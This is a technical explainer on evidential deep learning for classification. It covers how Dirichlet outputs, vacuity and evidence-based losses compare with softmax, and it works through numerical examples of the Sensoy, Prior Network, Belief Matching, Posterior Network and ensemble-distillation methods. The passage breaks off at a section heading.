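# Evidential deep learning for classification: Dirichlet outputs, uncertainty and accuracy

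## What does a Dirichlet output say that class probabilities do not?

Evidential deep learning trains neural networks to classify inputs and to output a measure of uncertainty with every answer. An ordinary network outputs one probability per class, but an evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. A user can calculate both the class probabilities and the amount of support behind them from those parameters. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method in its standard form. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs only one network and one pass through it, while most rival methods need many networks or passes.

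### Softmax and the missing total

In nearly every neural classifier, the last layer produces a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and users commonly read that probability as the network's confidence.

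Softmax keeps the ratios between the classes' exponentiated logits but discards their total. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to about 11, so the probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With logits (7, 6, 5), the exponentials sum to about 1,650, but the probabilities are exactly the same. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when each exponential is divided by the total. Practical softmax code relies on this when it subtracts the largest logit from all of them so that no exponential exceeds one, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes.

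Malinin and Gales (2018) pointed out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that a softmax output is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the exponentials of the logits, and that multiplying all the parameters by the same factor leaves this mean unchanged. The usual training loss depends only on the mean, so it does not constrain the sum of the parameters. The total that softmax discards is therefore not a measure of uncertainty. For the total to carry information, the network needs a loss that depends on it, which evidential methods provide.

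Overconfidence motivated this work. Users want confidence scores to be calibrated, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. The usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score uses the predicted probabilities of all classes. For each example, it sums the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth (one for the correct class, zero for the rest), then averages the sums over all examples. Lower is better for both measures.

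In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training lowers the loss by raising the network's confidence.

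However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Sensoy and colleagues had blamed the exponential in softmax for inflating the top probability, but that can't be the full explanation if newer networks with the same output function are underconfident. Miscalibration on familiar images also has a simple remedy. Dividing all the logits by one constant, fitted on held-out data after training, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

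The better argument for a richer output comes from inputs that differ from the training data. Hekler and colleagues found that the simple remedies for overconfidence lose their effect as images become more corrupted, and can even do harm. Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on handwritten digits and then gradually rotated an image of a 1. The network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probability for the wrong class. Rescaling the outputs by a single constant helps little, because it also lowers confidence on upright digits. The closest softmax can come to "don't know" is an even split between the classes, which is also the correct output when the classes really are equally likely.

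### The Dirichlet distribution, evidence and vacuity

With three classes, every possible list of class probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre represents an even split. Softmax outputs one point, while a Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over the triangle and may be concentrated around one point or cover the whole area.

For K classes, the Dirichlet distribution has K positive concentration parameters, α₁, …, α_K. Its density at a list of probabilities (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k − 1). If every α is 1, every exponent is zero and the density is flat, so all lists are equally likely. The total concentration, S, is the sum of the parameters. The expected probability of class k is m_k = α_k / S, and the variance of that class's probability is m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1). For the same expected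 probabilities, a larger S therefore means a narrower distribution.

In the standard method the network's logits pass through a function that never goes below zero, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the evidence values e_k, one per class, and four definitions do the rest:

- concentration parameter: α_k = e_k + 1
- belief mass: b_k = e_k / S
- vacuity: u = K / S
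- expected probability: p̂_k = α_k / S = b_k + u / K

The belief masses and the vacuity always add up to one. With no evidence, S equals K, the Dirichlet is flat, and vacuity is 1. As evidence grows, vacuity approaches 0. The last line shows that converting the output to ordinary probabilities divides the vacuity evenly among the classes. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) calls this map from logits to Dirichlet parameters the classical evidential classifier.

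Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes in which the network outputs evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others. The Dirichlet parameters are then (41, 1, …, 1), and their sum S is 50. The belief mass for the favoured class is 40/50 = 0.8, the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2, and the expected probability is 41/50 = 0.82, with 0.02 for each of the other nine classes. A softmax classifier could output the same ten probabilities, but not the vacuity.

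The difference is clearest when the classes tie. Dir(2, 2, 2) and Dir(20, 20, 20) both have a mean of one third for every class, so they give the same class probabilities. But the vacuity is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and the standard deviation of each class's probability is about 0.18 and 0.06 respectively. The true probabilities could be quite lopsided under Dir(2, 2, 2), but under Dir(20, 20, 20) they are fairly certain to be about equal.

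The two sets of logits from earlier have the same softmax probabilities but different Dirichlet outputs. Used directly as evidence, (2, 1, 0) gives parameters (3, 2, 1), a vacuity of 0.5 and a top probability of 0.5. The logits (7, 6, 5) give (8, 7, 6), a vacuity of about 0.14 and a top probability of 0.38. So the evidential output changes the class probabilities as well as adding a vacuity value. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the method works because of this sensitivity to the size of the logits. They trace the sensitivity to the constant added to each class score and to an output function that grows more slowly than the exponential.

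### Where the evidence vocabulary comes from

The terms "belief" and "evidence" come from Dempster–Shafer theory, an approach to uncertain reasoning that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of the separate possibilities must sum to one. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reasoner assign some belief to the set of possibilities as a whole, which expresses ignorance about which of them is true. Audun Jøsang built subjective logic on this theory. His paper *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* defines an "opinion" as a statement of belief with an explicit share for uncertainty, and gives rules for reasoning with opinions.

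Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* uses an urn example to show how opinions connect to Dirichlet distributions. The urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone draws eight balls, seven red and one black. Adding one notional count for each colour gives 8 and 2, the parameters of a two-class Dirichlet (a beta distribution). The corresponding opinion has belief 0.7 in red, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. Either description can be converted exactly into the other.

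The standard Bayesian use of the Dirichlet also involves counting. If the prior has parameters α_k and one then observes N_k cases of class k, the updated distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters α_k + N_k (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021, *Prior and Posterior Networks*). The evidence of 40 in the ten-class example therefore has the same effect as 40 observations of that class. But a neural network computes its evidence with a function learned in training, rather than by counting observations, and a photograph in the training set usually has only one label. "Evidence" here means a number used as a count, and whether it can reasonably be called evidence depends on the training.

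The "plus one" is partly a convention too. Subjective logic allows any positive total for the notional starting counts, and the standard method fixes it at K, one per class. Evidence of 40 for one class therefore gives a vacuity of 0.2 with ten classes, but with 1,000 classes the vacuity is 0.96 and the favoured class gets an expected probability of about 0.04. Vacuity scores from problems with different numbers of classes are thus not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues argue for tuning the starting total.

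### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to read them

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data. Even someone who knew the true class probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*). Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on what one measures. In an example from Henning (2026), *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the 50/50 uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatoric if nobody measures the throw. If somebody does, the uncertainty becomes epistemic, because only the physics is left to learn.

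On the Dirichlet triangle, the distribution for a clear input should be narrow and sit in one corner. For a boundary input, where two or more classes are about equally probable, it should be narrow and sit between the corners. For an out-of-distribution input, one from a different source or class than the training data, it should be flat. Malinin and Gales call the uncertainty in this last case "distributional" and keep "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Most later authors use "epistemic" for both.

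Several formulas summarize the shape of a Dirichlet distribution as a single number. Most use entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable.

- The entropy of the mean takes the expected probabilities and ignores the spread around them. It measures total uncertainty, and an ordinary softmax classifier offers it as well.
- The expected entropy averages the entropy over all the lists of probabilities that the Dirichlet covers, and serves as the aleatoric part.
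- Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the expected entropy. It is large when the Dirichlet covers lists that disagree with one another, and serves as the epistemic part.
- Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet itself is. It peaks when the distribution is flat and can be negative.
- Vacuity depends only on S and the number of classes.

Worked out for four three-class Dirichlets, with natural logarithms, they give:

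| Parameters | Vacuity | Entropy of mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.02 | −2.93 |
| (58, 1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −6.19 |

The entropy of the mean is the same for the first three rows, from total ignorance to a well-supported tie, while vacuity and mutual information differ across them. Vacuity is the same for the well-supported tie and the well-supported clear answer in the last two rows, so it cannot by itself identify likely mistakes near a class boundary. Differential entropy depends on both the amount of evidence and how evenly it is split among the classes. Expected entropy, the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, rises from 0.83 to 1.08 as evidence for a tie accumulates, although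 more evidence should not change the randomness in the data. With little evidence, the aleatoric estimate is itself a guess, and Ulmer and colleagues note that critics have objected on these grounds to computing mutual information by subtracting expected entropy from the entropy of the mean.

Ulmer and colleagues also show the intended behaviour on the Iris data, which contains petal measurements for three species of flower. They trained an evidential network and compared it with two methods that each gave 50 predictions per flower. For a test point where two species overlap, the evidential network concentrated its distribution between those two species. For a point far from all the flowers, its distribution was almost flat, while the other methods still favoured two of the species. This is a handful of points on a very small dataset, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. They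 also warn in the survey that ordinary training does not by itself reward a network for behaving this way.

Researchers test an uncertainty score on a larger scale by measuring how well it ranks inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scores get 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is the average share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar as the threshold is loosened to catch more of them. Both can also measure how well a score detects wrong answers, and their values can differ widely for the same score. Malinin and Gales tested an ordinary network that got 8% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. Its confidence scores detected the errors with an AUROC of 92.4% but an AUPR of only 48.7%,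 because errors are rare and false alarms soon make up much of what is flagged. Random flagging would have an AUPR of about 8%.

### Why one pass was attractive

Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty existed well before 2018, but most of them required a lot of computation. An ensemble trains several networks separately and measures how much their answers differ, which multiplies the computation needed for training and for every prediction. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but runs it many times with random parts switched off. Bayesian neural networks replace each weight with a distribution over weights. The exact calculation is infeasible for all but small networks, so users approximate it by sampling, which Sensoy and colleagues say adds noise to the uncertainty estimate. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*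 that ensembles can require too much computation for applications that need rapid responses.

An evidential classifier keeps the ordinary architecture but replaces the softmax with a non-negative output function. One forward pass gives the Dirichlet parameters, and every measure in the table can be calculated from them by formula, without sampling. Malinin and Gales's Prior Network also needs only one pass and no sampling, but they trained it with out-of-distribution examples, whereas the method of Sensoy and colleagues needs only the usual labelled data.

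An evidential network requires less computation than an ensemble because it has only one set of weights, but this also means it has no other models to compare its predictions with. An ensemble's members have different weights, so their predictions can disagree, and that disagreement reflects how loosely the training data constrain the weights. An evidential network has to rely on the total concentration of its Dirichlet output instead, and researchers dispute whether a learned output can replace the comparison between models.

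## How is a network trained to output evidence?

A training set contains labels but no amounts of evidence. A photograph of a dog is labeled "dog", but the label does not specify whether the network should output evidence of 5 or 500 for that class. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss function, which scores its output on each example, so the loss function has to determine the amount of evidence as well as the class. Researchers have designed several losses that do this. They differ in how much evidence they reward, and some need extra data or models.

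### From logits to a prediction

The non-negative function that replaces softmax can take several forms. For a logit o, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, list three common choices:

- ReLU: e = max(0, o)
- softplus: e = log(1 + exp(o))
- exponential: e = exp(o)

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (8, 1, −3). ReLU turns them into evidence of (8, 1, 0), and adding one to each gives the concentration parameters (9, 2, 1). Their sum S is 12, so the vacuity is 3/12 = 0.25 and the expected probabilities are about (0.75, 0.17, 0.08). The network predicts the class with the most evidence, here the first. This class always has the highest expected probability, because the same amount is added to every class. If no class has any evidence, all classes have the same expected probability, and Sensoy and colleagues treat such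 an output as a refusal to answer.

Softplus would turn the same logits into evidence of about (8.0, 1.3, 0.05), which is nearly the same result. The exponential would give about (2981, 2.7, 0.05) and a vacuity of 0.001. Exponential networks aren't always this confident, because training adjusts the logits to the function, and a logit of about 2.1 is enough for evidence of 8. The more important difference is in how the functions treat negative logits. ReLU maps them all to exactly zero, so a small change in a negative logit doesn't change the output and the gradient is zero. This is one cause of the accuracy losses discussed later. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, but Gao and colleagues report that researchers now mostly prefer softplus or the exponential.

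### The three losses of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses for the Dirichlet output. If c is the correct class, y_k is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and p̂_k is the expected probability of class k, the losses for one example are:

- marginal likelihood: log S − log α_c
- expected cross-entropy: ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)
- expected squared error: Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

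The sums run over all the classes. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers.

The marginal-likelihood loss averages the probability of the correct label over the Dirichlet distribution and takes the negative logarithm. That average is α_c / S, so the loss is the cross-entropy of the expected probability. If the first class is correct in the example, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288.

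The expected cross-entropy reverses the order by taking the negative logarithm for each list of probabilities and then averaging the results over the Dirichlet. When the parameters are whole numbers, the difference between the two digamma values is a short sum of fractions: ψ(12) − ψ(9) = 1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11 = 0.302. This is slightly more than 0.288 because the Dirichlet also covers some lists in which the first class has a low probability, and the negative logarithm gives those lists a high loss.

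The order affects how each loss depends on the total concentration. Multiplying all the parameters by ten gives (90, 20, 10), which has the same expected probabilities but a much narrower distribution. The marginal-likelihood loss stays at 0.288, while the expected cross-entropy falls to 0.289. Only the expected cross-entropy decreases when the distribution narrows around the same mean. The marginal-likelihood loss still affects the amount of evidence, because each parameter equals the evidence plus one. With three classes, an expected probability of 0.99 requires evidence of 197 for the correct class, even if the other two have none.

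The expected squared error is the sum of squared differences used in the Brier score, averaged over the Dirichlet. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the loss splits into an error part and a variance part. In the example, the error part is 0.25² + 0.17² + 0.08², or 0.097 before rounding the probabilities. The variance part is the sum of the variances of the three class probabilities, 0.031, which brings the total to 0.128. With the parameters (90, 20, 10), the error part would still be 0.097, but the variance part would be only 0.003.

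Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their experiments, the other two losses led to excessively high belief masses and less stable performance. They left the theoretical explanation to future work. One possible reason is that the error part of the squared-error loss cannot exceed 2 for any example, whereas both logarithmic losses grow without limit as the network assigns more evidence to a wrong class, so a few badly misclassified examples can have a large effect on training.

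They also proved three properties of the squared error:

- For every class, the variance part is smaller than the error part, so fitting the label has priority over narrowing the distribution. For the first class in the example, the two are 0.014 and 0.063.
- Adding evidence for the correct class always reduces the error part.
- Removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most of it also reduces the error part. In the example, removing the single unit for the second class leaves (9, 1, 1) and cuts the error from 0.097 to 0.050.

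These results show whether evidence should increase or decrease, but they don't give a target amount. If an example always has the same label, its loss keeps falling as the evidence for that label grows. The total loss is 0.076 with evidence of (8, 0, 0) and 0.0014 with evidence of (80, 0, 0). No finite amount of evidence minimizes the loss, so the amount the network learns to output depends partly on how long it is trained.

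Later variants change the weight of the two parts. Chen and colleagues, who argued for tuning the starting total, also removed the variance part. Gao and colleagues explain that this was meant to reduce overconfidence, since a network can shrink the variance just by outputting more evidence. I-EDL multiplies each class's contribution to the loss by a factor that is large when the class has little evidence. For the parameters (9, 2, 1), the factors are about 0.12, 0.64 and 1.64. I-EDL also adds a term that discourages excessive evidence.

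### The evidence penalty

A network trained with the squared error alone can still output evidence for wrong classes. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits may learn that a large circle is evidence for a zero, but some sixes also contain a large circle. Lowering the evidence from circles would reduce the loss on those sixes but increase the loss on zeros. If there are only a few such sixes, the increase would be larger than the reduction, so the network continues to output evidence for zero when given one of them.

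The authors considered such evidence tolerable when the network still classifies the six correctly. When it doesn't, they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero, which is the "I do not know" output. They therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The calculation has three steps:

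1. Replace the correct class's concentration parameter with 1 and leave the others as they are.
2. Compute the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the uniform one, whose parameters are all 1.
3. Multiply the result by a weight λ and add it to the squared-error loss.

The replacement in the first step masks the correct class, so the network can gather evidence for it without penalty. If the first class is correct in the example, masking turns (9, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 1). The divergence from the uniform Dirichlet is log 3 − 5/6 = 0.265, which comes entirely from the single unit of evidence for the second class. If the second class is correct instead, masking gives (9, 1, 1), and the penalty rises to 2.118 because the eight units of evidence for the first class are now misleading.

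The table shows how all the quantities change with the correct label. In the last column, the network outputs no evidence, so the label makes no difference.

| | (9, 2, 1), first class correct | (9, 2, 1), second class correct | (1, 1, 1), any class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.288 | 1.792 | 1.099 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.302 | 2.020 | 1.500 |
| Squared error: error part | 0.097 | 1.264 | 0.667 |
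| Squared error: variance part | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| Evidence penalty | 0.265 | 2.118 | 0 |
| Squared error plus penalty, λ = 1 | 0.393 | 3.413 | 0.833 |

The variance part is the same in the first two columns because it does not depend on the label. When the second class is correct, reducing all the evidence to zero cuts the loss from 3.41 to 0.83. Without the penalty, it would only cut the loss from 1.29 to 0.83. Moving the eight units to the second class and removing the rest would lower the loss further, to 0.076, but the network can only do that if it can tell the classes apart.

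The penalty also applies to correct predictions. In the first column, it is about twice as large as the rest of the loss, even though the network predicts the correct class and assigns only one unit of evidence to incorrect classes.

If the penalty applied at full strength from the start, it could stop the network from learning. An untrained network misclassifies most examples, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to output no evidence for any of them. Sensoy and colleagues therefore set λ to t/10 in training epoch t (one epoch is one pass through the training data) and keep it at 1 from the tenth epoch on. In the fifth epoch, for instance, the penalty of 2.118 adds 1.059 to the loss. The gradual increase gives the network time to learn examples that it gets wrong at first. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) keeps the ten-epoch increase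 but multiplies it by an adjustable strength.

Both the squared error and the penalty are computed only on labelled training examples, so neither rewards the network for outputting low evidence on an input unlike those examples, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. The method relies on the network producing little evidence when it doesn't find the patterns it has learned. Other researchers have looked for training targets that make this more likely.

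### Other targets for a Dirichlet output

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) compares several Dirichlet methods by their losses and by whether they need out-of-distribution data, an ensemble or a density model. The table below gives a similar comparison of the main ones and adds Belief Matching.

| Method | Training target | Extra data or models |
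|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | The label, with no evidence for wrong classes | None |
| Prior Network | A narrow Dirichlet for training examples and a flat one for unfamiliar inputs | Out-of-distribution examples |
| Belief Matching | A uniform Dirichlet updated with the label | None |
| Posterior Network | A uniform Dirichlet updated with the label, with evidence limited by a density model | A density model for each class, trained together with the classifier |
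| Ensemble distillation | The predictions of several networks | A trained ensemble |

#### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales addressed unfamiliar inputs by including some in the training data. For ordinary examples, the target is a Dirichlet concentrated in the corner of the correct class, with a total concentration set by hand to 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. For out-of-distribution examples, the target is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the network's output.

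The true range of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so the extra examples have to stand in for it. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, which shows different objects, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and they used CIFAR-10 for one trained on house numbers. For handwritten digits, they generated artificial images with a statistical model adjusted to produce images at the edge of the training data. A suitable second dataset can be harder to find outside image recognition. Kopetzki and colleagues removed one class from the training data for two datasets of tabular measurements and used that class as the out-of-distribution set.

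The original loss works poorly when classes overlap. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced this to the direction of the KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. For example, an input may belong to the first or second of three classes with equal probability, with targets of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) for the two labels. The original direction, from target to output, combines these targets into a distribution with one peak in each of two corners, and heavily penalizes the network for giving little density to either peak. A single Dirichlet can cover both corners only by spreading out, so the network outputs a low total concentration, as if the input were unfamiliar.

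Reversing the direction instead averages the parameters of the two targets, which gives (51, 51, 1). This Dirichlet has a single narrow peak midway between the two corners, the intended output when two classes are known to be equally likely. The reversed loss also gave a lower error rate on CIFAR-10, at 7.5%, compared with 14.7% for the original loss used alone and 8.0% for an ordinary network. In their 2018 experiments, Malinin and Gales had achieved an error rate of 8.5% by adding ordinary cross-entropy to the original loss.

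#### Belief Matching

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, derived their training target from the Bayesian rule for updating a Dirichlet distribution. They start with a uniform prior and treat each training image's label as one observation. For an image of the first of three classes, the updated distribution has parameters (2, 1, 1). Their method, Belief Matching, trains the network to approximate this distribution and needs no extra data or models.

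The loss is a standard one from variational inference, a family of methods for approximating Bayesian updates. It adds the expected cross-entropy to λ times the KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet and the uniform prior. The KL term resembles the evidence penalty but has no mask, so evidence for the correct class also increases it. For the parameters (9, 2, 1) with the first class correct, the unmasked divergence is 1.769, compared with 0.265 for the masked one. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.302 + 1.769 = 2.071. The output (2, 1, 1) has a loss of 1.099, the lowest possible, so minimizing the loss should reduce the evidence for the correct class from eight units to one.

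One unit of evidence per image is correct by the Bayesian rule, but it leaves the expected probability of the right class at only 0.5 with three classes and lower with more. A prior with smaller starting counts would give the label more weight, but Joo and colleagues found it hard to train a network this way because the gradients of the loss become very large when the concentration parameters are close to zero. They instead kept the uniform prior and reduced λ, which gives the same ratios between the parameters. The target for the correct class becomes 1 + 1/λ, so λ = 0.01 gives (101, 1, 1). The Prior Network in the illustration above has the same target for ordinary examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that several of these losses share one target, which matters for the dispute over what the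 evidence means.

Unlike the standard method, Belief Matching uses the exponentials of the logits as the concentration parameters without adding one, so its expected probabilities are the softmax probabilities. A programmer can switch an existing classifier to this method by replacing its loss function, with almost no extra computation.

#### Posterior Networks

In all of the methods so far, a network can output any amount of evidence for an input it never saw in training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, regarded this as a basic weakness of Prior Networks. They also argued that no set of out-of-distribution examples can represent everything outside the training data. In their Posterior Network, evidence comes from a density model, which estimates how common inputs of each kind are within a class:

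1. An encoder network converts the input into a short list of numbers, its position in a "latent space".
2. For each class, a separate density model calculates how densely that class's training examples fill the space around that position.
3. The evidence for a class is this density multiplied by the number of training examples in the class.
4. Adding one gives the concentration parameter, as in the standard method.

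Suppose there are 5,000 training images per class and the densities at some position are 0.0016, 0.0002 and 0. The evidence is then (8, 1, 0), and the parameters are again (9, 2, 1).

The density models are normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping the total probability at one. As a result, the evidence for a class, added up over the latent space, equals the number of training examples in that class. More evidence in one region means less in the others, so evidence must be low in most of the space even without training on out-of-distribution examples. But this limit applies to the latent space, not to the images, so an unfamiliar image gets little evidence only if the encoder places it away from the training images.

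The encoder and the density models train together. Their loss is the expected cross-entropy minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy, a term that discourages very narrow distributions. With a uniform prior, this loss equals Belief Matching's up to a constant. Charpentier and colleagues set the entropy's weight λ to 0.00001, which by the formula 1 + 1/λ corresponds to a target of 100,000 units of evidence for the correct class. The loss therefore restrains the evidence only weakly, and the density model limits it more.

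#### Ensemble distillation

The methods above all derive their targets from labels or from researchers' choices. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, instead used the disagreement between networks. They trained an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points. For every training input, they recorded each network's list of predicted class probabilities. They then trained a single network to output a Dirichlet under which those lists are as likely as possible.

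The closer together the ensemble members' predictions are, the narrower the best-fitting Dirichlet. If their probabilities for the first class averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, the first parameter would be about 9 and the parameters would total about 12, as in (9, 2, 1). Ordinary distillation trains a single network on the ensemble's average prediction, so it loses the spread.

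The ensemble still has to be trained, but the finished network needs only one pass per prediction. Training requires no out-of-distribution examples, although the network can learn about disagreement only if the ensemble's members disagree on the training inputs. A Dirichlet also can't represent every pattern of disagreement. If half the members give the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, no Dirichlet has a peak at both values. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions may be necessary.

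Training can be difficult because the ensemble's predictions on the training data are mostly close to a corner of the triangle, while a new network's Dirichlet has most of its density near the centre, so the two barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues first divide the logits of both by a constant greater than one, which moves the predictions towards the centre, and gradually reduce the constant to one during training. This does not fully solve the problem when there are very many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021), as summarized in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), instead constructs a "proxy" Dirichlet from the ensemble's predictions for each input. The network then learns to match the proxy by minimizing the reversed KL divergence, which had also improved Prior Networks.

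## Why does accuracy usually change so little?

The losses described above change how much evidence a network outputs, but accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first. Two networks can assign very different amounts of evidence to the same images and predict the same classes.

### The order of the classes decides the prediction

An evidential classifier predicts the class with the most evidence, and dividing every concentration parameter by their total, S, doesn't change which class that is. S can change without affecting the prediction as long as the classes keep their order. For example, the parameters (3, 2, 1), (9, 2, 1) and (900, 200, 100) have totals of 6, 12 and 1,200, but all lead to the same prediction.

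The usual output functions also keep the order of the logits, although ReLU is a partial exception because it can leave classes with negative logits tied at zero evidence. For the logits (8, 1, −3), the top probability is 0.999 with softmax, 0.75 with ReLU evidence and 0.73 with softplus evidence, but the first class has the highest probability in each case. Replacing softmax with softplus plus one in a trained network would therefore leave its accuracy unchanged on any test set, but it would not turn the total into a measure of uncertainty.

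An evidential network can thus differ in accuracy from a softmax network only if its training leads it to rank the classes differently, for instance because it learns different features. In theory this should be uncommon, because cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A flexible enough network with enough data would therefore learn the same ranking from either loss.

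The evidential and ordinary losses also tend to move the logits in the same direction. Suppose a network outputs the logits (8, 1, −3) and the second class is correct. The slope of softmax cross-entropy is about 0.999 for the first logit and −0.999 for the second. With ReLU evidence, the slopes of the marginal-likelihood loss are 1/12 ≈ 0.083 and 1/12 − 1/2 ≈ −0.417. Training moves each logit against its slope, so both losses lower the first logit and raise the second. The step sizes differ, though. Pandey and colleagues show that softmax cross-entropy lets a network learn from every training example, but some evidential networks can't, which can reduce their accuracy on tasks with many classes.

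Evidence can also grow during training while accuracy barely changes. Sensoy trained LeNet on handwritten digits with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss in the notebook *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*. Between the 20th and 50th epochs, the average total evidence for correctly classified test digits grew from 46.7 to 56.2. Test accuracy rose from 98.77% to 98.80%, a gain of three digits out of 10,000.

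### How close an evidential loss is to an ordinary one

The class-order argument is exact for the output layer, but it doesn't cover the training. Hayta and colleagues, in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, took up that part of the question in May 2026. They compared the losses that average over the whole Dirichlet distribution with "plug-in" losses, which apply an ordinary loss to the mean of the Dirichlet. For smooth losses, they proved that

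expected loss = loss at the mean + R,

where the size of R is at most a constant divided by S + 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Approximate the loss for any list of probabilities by its value at the mean, plus a term proportional to the deviation from the mean, plus a term that depends on the squared deviation.
2. Average over the Dirichlet. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so the middle term disappears.
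3. Squared deviations average to the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet, which all have S + 1 in the denominator.

For the squared error, R is exactly the variance part of the loss. In the earlier example, R is 24% of the loss for the parameters (9, 2, 1), where S is 12, but only 3% for (90, 20, 10), where S is 120. When S is that large, the network is minimizing nearly the ordinary squared error of its class probabilities.

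Cross-entropy needs a separate proof, because its slope grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The result is similar, but it holds only where the expected probability of the correct class stays above a fixed minimum. When the first class is correct, the expected cross-entropy exceeds the plug-in version by 0.014 for (9, 2, 1) and by 0.0014 for (90, 20, 10). When the second class is correct, the differences are 0.228 and 0.021.

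The two losses therefore differ most on examples that the network misclassifies with little evidence, and the network still has to learn from these examples. Hayta and colleagues describe their theorem as an approximation for high evidence. It compares the values of the losses rather than the networks trained with them, and it omits the evidence penalty. So the theorem makes similar accuracy plausible but does not guarantee it.

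A softmax classifier's output is the mean of a Dirichlet whose concentration parameters are the exponentials of the logits. Its usual training loss, the plug-in cross-entropy, is the same as the marginal-likelihood loss of 2018. An evidential network trained with this loss and no evidence penalty therefore differs from a softmax classifier only in how it converts logits into concentration parameters.

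### Tests on the same network

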